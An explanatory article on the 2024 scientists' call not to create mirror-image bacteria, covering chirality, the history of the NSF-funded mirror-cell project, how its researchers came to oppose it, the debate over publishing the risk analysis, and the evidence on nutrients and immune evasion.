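# The 2024 call by scientists not to create mirror-image bacteria

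## What mirror bacteria are and what the 2024 statement asked

A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical microbe made entirely of molecules that are mirror images of the ones in ordinary living things. Nobody can yet make one. On 12 December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a short article in which 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such a microbe, argued that nobody should. They thought the capability was probably at least a decade away, so they were asking their field to give up a possible achievement before it was within reach. Some people want AI developers to make a similar agreement in advance about abilities that no AI system should have, and they can learn from how the biologists went about it and how far they have got.

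### Handedness

Chirality is the handedness of a molecule. A chiral molecule cannot be turned so that it matches its mirror image. The word comes from the Greek for hand, and hands are the usual example. In *Mirror Bacteria* (2025), the American Society for Microbiology tells readers to hold out both hands, palms up, and try to lay one on top of the other. The thumbs stick out on opposite sides. The two hands have the same parts joined in the same order, but a left glove fits only the left hand.

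Glucose, the sugar that most cells burn for energy, also has two mirror-image forms, with the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged oppositely in space. The two are hard to tell apart in a beaker because, as McCarty and Moorhouse explain in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, mirror-image molecules melt at the same temperature and dissolve equally well in water. The difference is large in a living body because the proteins that bind the sugar are chiral too, and their pockets fit one form much as a glove fits one hand. Nearly all life on Earth uses the right-handed form of glucose.

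That uniformity extends to most of the large molecules of life. Every known organism builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and the proteins encoded in its genes from left-handed amino acids. There are small exceptions, such as glycine, a standard amino acid that is achiral (identical to its mirror image), and the right-handed amino acids that bacteria put into their cell walls. Anything built to the general pattern is called "natural-chirality". Nobody knows for certain why life uses these forms rather than their mirror images. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, see no sign that the natural versions are inherently better.

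A 1992 experiment that McCarty and Moorhouse recount illustrates the point about fit. Three researchers at the Scripps Research Institute in California made an HIV enzyme that cuts short protein chains, in both its natural and its mirror form. Each version cut only the chains of its own handedness. A mirror enzyme therefore works well as long as the molecules it acts on are also mirrored.

This is also why evolution cannot produce a mirror organism. Evolution works by small changes, and each one has to leave the organism alive. A bacterium with one reversed component would have a part that fits badly with thousands of others, and it would sicken or die long before the rest could be reversed. McCarty and Moorhouse compare this to a country where drivers drifted by chance onto one side of the road. Once the signs and cars have been adapted to that side, no driver can start a switch by changing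 over alone. Adamala and colleagues likewise argue that evolution would have to reverse all of an organism's complex molecules at once, which it cannot do. According to Cooper and Sweere, the only natural route would be for life to begin again from scratch.

A mirror bacterium will exist only if somebody builds one, so there would be no danger if everyone kept to a decision not to build it. This is an unusual starting point for policy, because a natural threat like influenza will keep producing new strains whatever laboratories decide.

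Chemists already make mirror molecules, which are single biological molecules, such as proteins, built with the opposite handedness. Drug developers like them because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so they last longer than ordinary protein drugs. The molecules in a dose cannot copy themselves, so their number can only fall. A mirror bacterium would be made of the same sort of material but would reproduce, and the 38 scientists who issued the statement feared that immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria would have similar trouble attacking it. Mark Davis, a Stanford immunologist and one of the 38, said in an interview with Stanford that making mirror proteins by chemistry carries none of these risks and has plausible benefits, while a whole mirror organism is a potential pathogen.

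Mirror life is the wider term for any self-reproducing organism made of mirror molecules. The scientists focused on bacteria but noted that many of their concerns might also apply to other forms.

### The statement of December 2024

The three-page article appeared online on 12 December and in print on 20 December. Most of the supporting argument is in a separate 299-page document published with it, the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria: Feasibility and Risks*. A working group chaired by John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics institute in the United States, and Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, produced the article. Jaspreet Pannu, a physician and postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, led the writing with a core group of five others. All 38 authors commented on later drafts, but only 19 are credited with helping to write the technical report.

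The group included people who engineer cells, as well as immunologists, plant scientists, microbial ecologists, evolutionary biologists, biosecurity specialists and researchers who work on detecting life on other planets. This mix was needed because chemists and synthetic biologists can assess whether a mirror cell can be built, but have little special knowledge of what it would do in a lung or a field of wheat. McCarty and Moorhouse count 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates in the group. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, set up to support discussion and research on the subject, paid for part of the work with money from several philanthropic donors. One of them, Open Philanthropy, also contributed staff and funded some of the authors directly.

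Accounts differ on how many countries the authors came from. McCarty and Moorhouse wrote ten, while JCVI's press release, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), describes the authors as "working in nine countries". The affiliations in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, the manuscript by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, confirm nine: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Singapore, India, Japan, Germany, France and Brazil. A count by nationality might differ, but the manuscript's list does not give nationalities. Well over half of the authors work in the United States.

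Their main recommendation was that nobody should create mirror bacteria or any other mirror organism, even with built-in safeguards against escape, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create one. A critic would need positive grounds for thinking that the danger is not extraordinary. Showing that the danger is uncertain would not be enough, because the scientists already acknowledge that their analysis "is necessarily uncertain".

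The authors did not say how much evidence would count as compelling or who would judge it. None of the research they proposed involves making a mirror bacterium, which would be the most direct way to get that evidence. Given what they feared, this limit is hard to avoid, but it means any reassurance would have to come from indirect evidence.

The scientists recommended that research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted, and that funders say openly that they will not pay for it. They also said that governments and others should prevent the production of a few precursors, meaning components or techniques that would bring researchers closer to making a mirror bacterium, and should consider monitoring purchases of some raw materials and passing further laws. They wanted these measures reviewed regularly as the science advances.

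The scientists said that work on mirror molecules for medicine or basic research should continue without new restrictions. They said the same of much of the work on synthetic cells, which are living cells assembled from non-living parts. Nobody had yet made one. In case prevention fails, they suggested that openly run international programmes might study how to detect a mirror bacterium and limit some of the harm.

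All of this is advice. The article is a published opinion and, according to a note at the end, the views are those of the individuals and not of any organisation they belong to. It bound no university, funder or government, and it did not formally bind the 38 either. Although they used the phrase "not be permitted", the authors had no power to grant or refuse permission, and they did not name a body that should do so. In 2026 Kalra, Crawford and colleagues were still urging American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties, because these take so long, in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

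The authors called their recommendations "a starting point for further discussion" and said they would welcome arguments and evidence they had not considered. They planned meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore where others could go through the findings. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and another of the 38 authors, told the university that he expected criticism from people who would like to try making mirror bacteria on their own and who would call the group chicken. He also worried that the technical report might add to a general fear of biotechnology.

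### Renunciation, moratorium or ban

Journalists and officials have described the request differently. The New York Times (2024) reported a call for a ban on research that could lead to such an organism. *Mirror Life*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, described a call for a moratorium. The scientists who made the request have not been consistent either. In a comment for JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, Craig Venter said that a halt was warranted "until we can better understand the risks", which suggests a pause. Davis told Stanford that by thinking about mirror life now "we can prevent that future completely", which suggests a permanent halt. In a 2026 essay for Scientific American, *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them*, one co-author reported broad agreement that mirror organisms should never be created,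 then recommended a moratorium a few paragraphs later.

A moratorium is a halt that is temporary or lasts until stated conditions are met. People who call for one usually regard the goal as legitimate, or at least as undecided, and want time to prepare for it. In 2019 a group of scientists writing in *Nature* called for a moratorium on editing human genes in ways that children would inherit. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that they wanted a temporary stop with no fixed end date, not a permanent ban. Under their plan, countries could later approve particular uses if certain conditions were met.

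A ban is a rule that an authority imposes and can enforce, even on people who disagree with it. In a renunciation, people who could pursue a goal decide not to, with no planned date for resuming. This needs no authority, so it applies only to the people who make the decision.

The 2024 statement is closer to a renunciation than a moratorium, though there is a fair case for calling it a moratorium because its objection would fall away if reassuring evidence emerged. Unlike the gene-editing proposal, it set no waiting period and laid out no steps towards an eventual go-ahead. Adamala and colleagues judged that the benefits of mirror bacteria are limited and that there are other ways to get most of them, so nobody has much reason to look for the reassuring evidence. If nothing further happens, the work stays stopped. The condition lets Adamala and colleagues change their minds if they turn out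 to be wrong, and it would be odd for scientists to leave it out.

Only a few of the 38 authors, though, had wanted to build a mirror cell and so renounced anything by signing. The rest, such as ecologists who had never planned to build one, were making a recommendation, which included asking governments to consider a ban. Co-authors later wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. If they are right, the voluntary halt has worked so far, though nobody was close to succeeding and stopping meant giving up fairly little.

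Researchers who want their field to give up a goal have to do more than announce it. Someone has to notice the danger, and the people best placed to notice it are often the ones who want the result. They then have to judge how much harm it could do without making the thing they are worried about. If they decide to stop, they must say which work stops, even though the same techniques are used in both harmless and dangerous projects. Funders, institutions and governments have to turn a statement of opinion into commitments, and someone has to check that these are kept. Throughout this process, anyone who did not sign still has an incentive to be first.

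## How researchers who wanted to build a mirror cell came to oppose it

Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, had described one of his laboratory's aims as a stepping stone "towards ultimately creating a fully synthetic mirror-image organism". Eric Kool, a chemist at Stanford, wrote on his website that with a billion dollars and ten years he would assemble a team to build a mirror bacterium, because it would be fun and probably useful. He expected somebody to build one within ten or twenty years anyway. McCarty and Moorhouse quoted both men on 12 December 2024, the same day that Kay and 37 others publicly asked that nobody create mirror bacteria.

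### Why anyone wanted one

Mirror cells attracted researchers partly because they would be hard to build. Assembling a living cell from non-living parts would show that biologists understand what the parts do. A mirror cell would be a stricter test because they could not use any working parts from nature. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism*, a 2026 feature in Noema, that "if we could make a mirror cell, then we could make anything".

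Researchers also hoped to learn something about the origin of life. All known organisms descend from a single ancestor, so biologists have only one family of life to study and cannot easily tell whether a feature such as handedness is necessary or an accident. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors, pointed out to Zadeh that a mirror cell would be the first organism outside that family.

The practical argument for building a mirror bacterium was that it could in principle mass-produce mirror molecules for medicine, much as drug companies already use ordinary bacteria to make proteins. Jack Szostak, who co-chaired the group behind the 2024 statement, told Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that this argument no longer held because chemists could now make the molecules without a cell. The remaining reason to build one was the scientific challenge. "You learn a lot by trying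 to do really hard things," he said. Szostak had already asked for a halt by then, so he had some reason to play down the benefits, and the Congressional Research Service still listed drug development as a possible purpose in January 2025. But if he is right, the researchers who decided against building a mirror cell gave up a major scientific achievement but very little medical benefit.

### The 2019 workshop and grants

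In September 2018 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, invited scientists to apply for a workshop on building a synthetic cell. It planned to bring up to 30 people to Northern Virginia from 25 February to 1 March 2019, and then to fund the best ideas with about $10 million (NSF, *Understanding the Rules of Life*, 2018). NSF put people from distant fields in one room and hired facilitators to push them towards bolder proposals (Osowski, *Unlikely gathering of scientists generates extraordinary research team*, 2019).

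A mirror bacterium suited that format very well. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, later told MIT Technology Review that "everybody" thought the idea was cool (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

UC San Diego announced the resulting project on 10 December 2019. Dillon wrote in the university's account, *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, that NSF was giving $4 million over four years to a team led by Neal Devaraj, a chemist at San Diego, and Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale. The other scientists on the project were Irene Chen of UCLA, Jonathan Karr of the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, and Adamala.

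McCarty and Moorhouse wrote of a three-million-dollar grant, while the Congressional Research Service counted two awards, one to San Diego and one to Yale, that came to nearly $4 million. The two figures are probably compatible, because Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the San Diego award alone at $2,814,014, which rounds to three million and leaves a little under $1.2 million for Yale. The two awards funded one project, and their total was a large share of what NSF had planned to spend on ideas from the workshop. Ornes reports that the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the German research ministry also paid for major projects in mirror biology, though the Congressional Research Service could not verify how much China and the European Union had spent.

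In its funding call, NSF cited the need to understand both deliberate misuse and accidental damage to natural systems, and said that every team should include a bioethics researcher. The mirror-cell team promised to assess "the risks and rewards of mirror life", and John Evans, a sociologist at San Diego, agreed to lead a bioethics advisory panel.

No one at the workshop studied how bodies fight infection. Glass told Ornes that he may have come closest, since he works with disease-causing microbes, but he does not study how they make their hosts ill. Ethicists can ask whether a project might do harm, but they need specialists to tell them how.

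Two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, had raised the danger back in 1992, in response to the Scripps experiment on the mirror HIV enzyme. McCarty and Moorhouse quote their warning that escaped mirror life would have "a built-in immunity to attack" from ordinary life, and that anyone hoping to make it should think this through before starting. A 2010 Wired story raised a similar fear. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and infectious disease specialist, told Ornes that synthetic biologists did not take the argument seriously twenty years ago because it was almost entirely theoretical. By 2019 it was less theoretical, but according to Glass, nobody thought to revisit the old concern.

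He blames specialisation. Chemists did not know how much progress biologists had made towards building ordinary cells from scratch, and biologists did not know how large the mirror molecules were that chemists could now make. Each group could therefore think a mirror cell was further off than it was.

### A foundation pays someone to worry

The inquiry that eventually stopped the work began outside the field. Around 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, began compiling research files on catastrophic biological risks. Someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019, the year of the NSF workshop, Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a group leader at the MIT Media Lab whose subjects included mirror life.

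Esvelt had faced a similar situation in 2013, when he helped to pioneer the gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population, and almost immediately began arguing for limits on its use. According to Ornes, Esvelt read about how microbes grow, what eats them and how immune systems recognise them, and came to suspect that nobody had properly examined the threat from mirror bacteria. He was not an expert in most of these subjects, so he had to ask people who were.

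He raised his worry with experts by telephone rather than publishing it. In February 2022 he described the problem to Relman over dinner at a restaurant outside Washington, hoping that Relman would find a mistake in it. Relman could not. After returning to California, Relman took the problem privately to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well. Relman told Ornes that he had wanted one of them to tell him it was not so bad, but "at every turn, that did not happen."

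Asking quietly had several advantages. If Esvelt was wrong, a few conversations would settle it, and no colleague's project would suffer from a false alarm. If he was right, publishing too soon might spread the idea before anyone had decided what to do about it. People also find it easier to change their minds in private, before they have defended a position in print. A public warning could also go unheeded, as the Purdue letter had for decades when nobody followed it up.

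As a result, the researchers working towards a mirror cell did not hear the argument for some time. On 21 March 2023, more than a year after the dinner, NSF's grant holders met to review their progress. The proceedings, the National Academies' *Reflections on the National Science Foundation's Understanding the Rules of Life Program* (2023), describe the long-term vision of Isaacs and Adamala's project as the construction of synthetic mirror cells. Isaacs spoke of a mirror system that could exist alongside the natural living world with almost no interaction between them, a separateness that would soon become the main reason for alarm.

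The delay probably did little harm, because the team was a long way from building a cell and the San Diego award was already due to end in August 2023. If the project had been two years from success, the same discretion would have been hard to defend.

Private consultation can also miss errors. Relman was asking people he knew, he was already worried when he asked, and he recalled that some part of the problem was new to each of them. An expert's failure to find a flaw in an argument on first hearing is weaker evidence that the argument is sound than a failure to find one after months of trying. The group that formed next tried to test the argument in this more thorough way.

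### Recruiting the builders

Relman joined Szostak and other researchers to see whether anyone could make a good argument that mirror life would not be a catastrophe. They had to decide whom to include. Outside critics such as ecologists and immunologists could speak freely because they had nothing to lose from a halt. The people trying to build the cell might be tempted to find reasons to go on, because they had grants, reputations and years of work at stake. They might also leak the discussion or rush to finish the cell.

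Outsiders could not judge how close the field was to building a mirror cell, and synthetic biologists could easily have dismissed a warning from outsiders alone as ignorance of the technology. The researchers trying to build one were also the people who would have to stop, so Relman's group brought them in. Adamala was among the first.

Ornes calls Adamala a natural choice because she had shared the NSF grant. Adamala wrote in a short essay, part of *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, autumn 2025), that she was included because she was already working on the safety of other new biotechnologies. Both reasons may be true, but the second suggests that a scientist who shared the grant but did not work on biosafety might have heard later.

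In late 2023 and early 2024, the conversations became more like an investigation. The organisers asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence if anyone built them. Vaughn Cooper, a microbiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Ornes, "It would be great if we were wrong."

Adamala told Zadeh that her change of mind "was very gradual." In the 2025 essay she explained that she had been working on one part of the problem and was not equipped to think about ecology or human health. Others showed her the evidence on both. The group could not imagine a definite way to make a mirror organism safe, so she concluded that nobody should make one and began to say so. She told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk first.

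In early 2024, Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy, visited Glass at the Venter Institute to ask whether the methods he had spent his career on could one day produce a mirror cell. At first he did not believe they could. They went through arguments and counterarguments, and "the more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," he told Ornes. Glass had more to fear from the answer than most because he had worked on synthetic cells for much of the previous 20 years, and a mirror cell was one possible use of them.

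Some immunologists also took convincing. Timothy Hand of the University of Pittsburgh, who had not been at the 2019 workshop, heard about mirror life in 2024 and was unconcerned, because the mammalian immune system can make antibodies against any shape. "Who cares if it's a mirror?" he remembered thinking. He changed his mind after looking at the steps that must happen before the body makes antibodies, several of which depend on handedness.

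Kay's change of mind is less well documented. His stated goal was to create a mirror organism, but by 12 December 2024 he had signed an article against creating one. According to McCarty and Moorhouse, the article's 38 authors also included recipients of the 2019 grant, as well as Craig Venter and the Harvard geneticist George Church, who had both worked on synthetic life for decades.

The researchers describe changing their minds when they learned what specialists in other fields already knew, and none cites a new experiment. This fits Glass's explanation of why they had missed the danger. Their change of view therefore rests on argument, and an argument can persuade a whole group and still be wrong. The accounts are also recollections, mostly from 2025 and 2026, by people who had by then publicly committed themselves to the conclusion.

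### Whether the funding shaped the answer

Open Philanthropy paid for Esvelt's early research, sent a staff member to see Glass, and later contributed staff and money to the work behind the statement, so critics have a reason to ask what the funder wanted to find. Zadeh and Ornes connect Open Philanthropy to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. Some people in the movement give great weight to everyone who might live in the future, and on that view even a small chance of human extinction can outweigh most present problems. Zadeh suggests that the quarrel over mirror life may be partly a difference in worldview.

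A funder with those beliefs will pay people to look for threats to human survival, and people paid to look for something are more likely to report finding it. Esvelt reasons as such a funder does. He told Ornes that losing the entire future is a risk "not worth any small fraction of the economy".

Still, the funder's interest is a better explanation for why somebody asked the question than for the answer they reached. Adamala, Glass and Kay had professional reasons to resist the conclusion, but they accepted it. NSF, the Chinese science foundation and the German ministry had all supported mirror biology, and none of them had produced a warning like Esvelt and Relman's. It would be more reassuring if a body with no stake in existential risk had repeated the analysis from scratch. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a long-established funder of science, has since also backed the Mirror Biology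 Dialogues Fund, which broadens the fund's support a little but is not an independent check of the analysis.

### Deciding to publish everything

By the middle of 2024 the group believed the danger was real and had to decide whom to tell. It could have briefed only governments and funders, in confidence. That would have kept the details from anyone who wanted to cause harm, and a few agencies could have cut off much of the money for the work without announcing it.

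The authors briefed officials before going public. According to Ornes, Relman spoke to policymakers at the White House, members of the defence community and the National Security Agency, and researchers met the National Institutes of Health and NSF. Glass said the group had also informed the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and Brazilian science funders, and had reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," he said. Late in 2024 he also briefed the security committee of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a forum of academics, companies and officials, on condition that nobody repeated what he said for a few weeks. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who was on that call, told Zadeh that she was horrified.

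Then, on 12 December, they published the article in *Science* together with the full technical report. Keeping their concerns secret would probably have let the work continue, because hundreds of chemists and biologists were by then working on pieces of the problem, and a confidential briefing in Washington would not have reached a graduate student in Hangzhou or Heidelberg. According to the technical report, well-intentioned research would probably produce a mirror organism eventually if nobody raised serious concerns.

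Publicity also creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A scientist who quietly gives up a goal cannot tell whether her rivals have done the same, and she may reasonably fear that she has only let one of them reach it first. When Adamala, Glass, Kay and Church signed the same article, they showed one another, and any funder who receives a proposal from someone else, that they no longer wanted to be the first to build a mirror cell.

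The authors could have published only the three-page summary and shared the long report with selected reviewers. A detailed account of why an organism would be dangerous might interest someone looking for one, and Esvelt told Ornes that people could turn mirror bacteria into weapons. Nobody can withdraw a published report, so anyone will still be able to read the analysis if the restraint fails in twenty years.

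Experts disagree about how much a malicious reader could do with the published literature. Zadeh quotes Church telling Harvard Magazine that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from it. A RAND physical scientist who contributed to the same Issues in Science and Technology discussion as Adamala thought that people bent on mass destruction could not do the long and expensive basic research themselves. They would need respectable laboratories to do most of it first, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them".

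Cost estimates support RAND's scientist. According to the technical report, as summarized by the Congressional Research Service, making mirror life within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. Small groups do not have that much money. If publication persuades the laboratories that do have it to stop, misusers probably lose far more from the missing research than they gain from the description of the danger, though this becomes less true as the techniques get cheaper.

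With only a summary, scientists would also have had to give up a goal on trust. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks a mirror bacterium would compete poorly and be unable to eat most of the available food, and he complained to Zadeh that supporters of a moratorium had not taken this seriously enough. No one can settle that dispute from three pages. Oehm told Zadeh in 2026 that the authors had hoped to hear of a fatal mistake in the long version but had not. This supports the analysis only modestly, because it is unclear how many qualified people have checked all 299 pages for errors.

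Ellington also objects to the timing, because he worries that scientists are raising the alarm 25 years early and may block discoveries that nobody can yet foresee. Alexander Titus, a computational biologist and a member of a US national commission on biotechnology and security, told Zadeh that it was starting to sound like "the boy who cried wolf". Their complaint has some force, since concern about mirror bacteria takes attention from diseases that exist. But if Adamala and Glass had waited until the cell was nearly finished, they would have been asking people to abandon it when it was most valuable to them.

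Zoloth expected the announcement to cause a public outcry and was shocked when it did not. Many synthetic biologists missed the announcement. In October 2025 Zadeh attended a synthetic biology competition in Paris that drew some 5,000 people, where Adamala sat on the only panel about mirror life. When the chair polled the audience at the start, about a third had read extensively about the subject, but most had heard of it only briefly or not at all. Awareness was probably lower among attendees who had not chosen to come to the session. The specialists who could build a mirror cell may all know about the subject by now, but many of the students who will join them do not.

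### How much of it was luck

In her 2025 essay, Adamala wrote that the case "shows that the system works to self-regulate", because researchers found the problem and stopped before it was too late. She also wrote that they were lucky, and that relying on luck should not be standard procedure.

She seems right about the luck but rather generous about the system. The formal safeguards in 2019 were NSF's review, its requirement for a bioethicist and the project's own ethics panel, and the project went ahead with all of them in place. Adamala herself says the team had no mechanism to warn it about dangers from fields it did not know. The warning came because one foundation was making a list of catastrophes, someone on its staff thought of mirror life, and Esvelt happened to know to call Relman. Scientists did regulate themselves once they had heard the argument, even though doing so set back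 some of their own plans. But the way they discovered this danger would not reliably reveal the next one.

McCarty and Moorhouse say it was also lucky that biologists could give up mirror life without closing down a whole field or losing a hugely valuable technology. If the danger had come from something like antibiotics, Adamala might have answered Esvelt's same questions differently.

She wants researchers either to learn how to spot such dangers or to have a colleague with the right expertise review their work from the start. In the summer of 2025, Evans, Devaraj and Isaacs, who had all worked on the 2019 project, argued with two co-authors that research on a risky path must pause for deliberation at fixed points. NSF's experience suggests that who takes part matters a great deal. The mirror-cell project had an ethics panel from the beginning, but it still took an immunologist to explain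 what a mirror bacterium might do inside a body.

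## Judging a danger that does not yet exist

The argument that changed Adamala's and Glass's minds has several steps. Outside the laboratory, a mirror bacterium would have to find food it could use, get past the immune systems of the animals and plants it entered, and survive the viruses and predators that kill ordinary bacteria. It would then have to spread faster than people could contain or treat it. The whole argument depends on the food, because a bacterium that could not grow would be harmless. The later steps depend less on one another, because a microbe that immune systems could defeat might still do great damage as an invasive species in soil or water.

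Adamala and colleagues are more confident about some steps than others. They write that mirror bacteria "would likely" evade many immune mechanisms and "may be" resistant to many predators. They say only that they cannot rule out the worst outcome, lethal infection across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They give no probability for the whole chain of steps. JCVI, the institute where Glass works, says it is not sure whether mirror bacteria would be a grave threat, though the scientists behind the statement believe the risk is not zero. The scientists are claiming that a catastrophe is plausible, which is easier to support and harder to refute than a forecast.

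Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, but Cooper and Sweere point out that symmetry allows some indirect tests. If a left hand fits a left glove, the right hand must fit the matching right glove equally well. In the same way, a mirror bacterium should respond to an ordinary drug exactly as an ordinary bacterium responds to the drug's mirror image, and chemists can already make some mirror-image drugs. This method works for molecules but not for a whole infection, because the reflection of a mirror bacterium in an ordinary mouse is an ordinary bacterium in a mirror mouse, which does not exist.

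### Finding food

Many of the 38 authors first assumed that a mirror bacterium would starve outside the laboratory because nature has so few mirror nutrients, Glass said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The technical report concluded the opposite. Many nutrients are achiral, meaning they have no handedness, so a mirror cell could use them as easily as an ordinary one. Bacteria take up nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur as simple achiral salts, so carbon is the nutrient likely to be scarce. Most sugars would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but some smaller carbon compounds are achiral.

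The evidence on whether mirror bacteria could find enough food comes from ordinary bacteria. Cooper and Sweere report that *E. coli*, the gut bacterium that most laboratories use, can live on a single suitable carbon compound at concentrations as low as 20 micrograms per litre, and that soil, fresh water and body tissues contain enough achiral carbon compounds (those identical to their mirror images). This evidence is a better guide than most analogies because an ordinary cell and its mirror twin are in the same position when all their food is achiral. If one grows on it in a sterile flask, the other should too.

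Outside the lab, mirror bacteria would have to compete with other microbes for food. Andrew Ellington, a University of Texas biochemist who thinks the alarm came decades too early, told Scientific American that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Cooper and Sweere partly agree. They expect a mirror bacterium to grow more slowly because it could not use ordinary sugars, which would put it at a disadvantage to its natural competitors. Deepa Agashe, an Indian microbiologist and another of the 38, also raised the competition for achiral food at a 2025 meeting, which DeMarco covered in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

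They reply that a population grows when births outnumber deaths, so a slow breeder can still do well if little kills it. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond divide and die at the same rate, and that viruses and predators cause 80 per cent of the deaths. A mirror bacterium that these enemies could not harm would die at only a fifth of the ordinary rate, so it could divide at a fifth of the ordinary rate and still keep its numbers steady. If viruses and predators cause only 20 per cent of the deaths, it would have to divide at 80 per cent of the ordinary rate, and a microbe living on leftovers might not manage that.

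These percentages are invented, but they show that Ellington and Cooper would have to settle how much the poor diet would slow growth and how much of the death rate comes from enemies that depend on handedness. Cooper and Sweere call viruses the most common cause of bacterial death, which supports their side, but they give no figure. Until someone measures both quantities in realistic conditions, Ellington could be right about many environments and wrong about others.

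It is also unknown whether substances in natural environments would poison a mirror cell. Dozens of them would be foreign to it. Cooper and Sweere say that the limited research so far, which exposed ordinary bacteria to mirror molecules, found harm only at concentrations higher than any in nature, and they call for more studies. At a workshop in Washington in September 2025, held by the National Academies at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, Douglas Cameron observed that some substances that cells produce are harmful in their mirror-image form. The National Academies' proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), attribute such points to individual speakers and do not present them as a consensus.

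Chika Uzoigwe, of NHS England, goes further than Ellington and predicts "almost insuperable disadvantages" for mirror organisms. He fairly points out that their defences and weapons would also have the wrong handedness, so they would fail against ordinary enemies. But he also expects their energy machinery to use up the cell's fuel instead of making it. That seems unlikely, because if every part of a cell is reversed, including the fuel, symmetry implies that the machinery should run just as well.

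### Getting past immune systems

When a bacterium enters an animal, sensors on the animal's cells first detect molecules typical of microbes and trigger a general immune response. Other cells swallow the bacterium, cut up its proteins and display the fragments to T cells, which help B cells make large amounts of antibody. Most of these steps require one chiral molecule to fit another. Adamala and colleagues argue that a mirror bacterium would therefore trigger only a weak general response, and that the body's enzymes could not cut its proteins into fragments to display.

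The best evidence for this comes from drug research. Long before many people worried about mirror bacteria, drug developers wanted to know whether mirror proteins provoke antibodies, because antibodies can stop a protein drug from working.

The first direct test used rubredoxin, a small bacterial protein. Researchers gave animals repeated doses of its natural and mirror forms with alum, a common vaccine ingredient that strengthens immune responses. The natural protein produced a strong antibody response, but the mirror protein did not. The mirror protein stayed in the body at least four times longer, so the lack of a strong response was not due to shorter exposure. The animals were mice, according to *Total synthesis and biochemical characterization of mirror image barnase* (Vinogradov, Evans and Pentelute, 2015).

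Later drug candidates gave the same result. *A Potent d-Protein Antagonist of VEGF-A is Nonimmunogenic, Metabolically Stable, and Longer-Circulating* compared the two forms of a protein that blocks a growth signal involved in eye disease and cancer. In mice, the natural form caused a strong immune response and the mirror form caused none. In an abstract on Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of molecules, Marinec and colleagues reported no response to another mirror protein, either during treatment or after injections under the skin. Ault-Riche (2017), in *Development of a potent D-protein inhibitor of VEGF-A with reduced immunogenicity*, also reported no response after repeated injections with a strong immune stimulant. Because this held for several differently shaped proteins, Ault-Riche suggested that mirror proteins in general provoke little immunity. Ault-Riche worked for Reflexion Pharmaceuticals,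 which was developing such drugs and had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the earlier rubredoxin test had given a similar result.

A more recent experiment shows where the immune response fails. In *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, Kleinman and colleagues made three fragments of bacterial protein, each in natural and mirror form. They immunised groups of four mice with the fragments alone, with an immune stimulant, attached to a large natural "carrier" protein, or with both. Neither form produced detectable antibodies alone. With only the stimulant, one of the three mirror fragments produced a moderate response. With the stimulant and the carrier, all three produced strong responses, mostly at least as strong as those to the natural versions.

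Mice can therefore make antibodies against mirror shapes, as Hand had assumed when he first heard about mirror life. But they seem to need the carrier, which gives their T cells some natural protein to recognise. A mirror bacterium would contain no natural protein, so the result broadly supports the 38 authors' account of how immunity would fail. However, one fragment worked without a carrier, even though it was the longest of the three and should have needed the most cutting up. So the failure is not complete, even for mirror molecules that the body has trouble cutting.

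Three reviewers commented on the study, which Open Philanthropy had funded. One wrote that the mirror fragments failed to provoke a response, which was true only of the bare fragments. Another pointed out, more usefully, that Kleinman and colleagues measured whether antibodies stuck to the fragments, not whether they would help to kill a bacterium. The same reviewer noted that the carrier preparations contained endotoxin, a bacterial substance that stimulates immunity and could have inflated the results.

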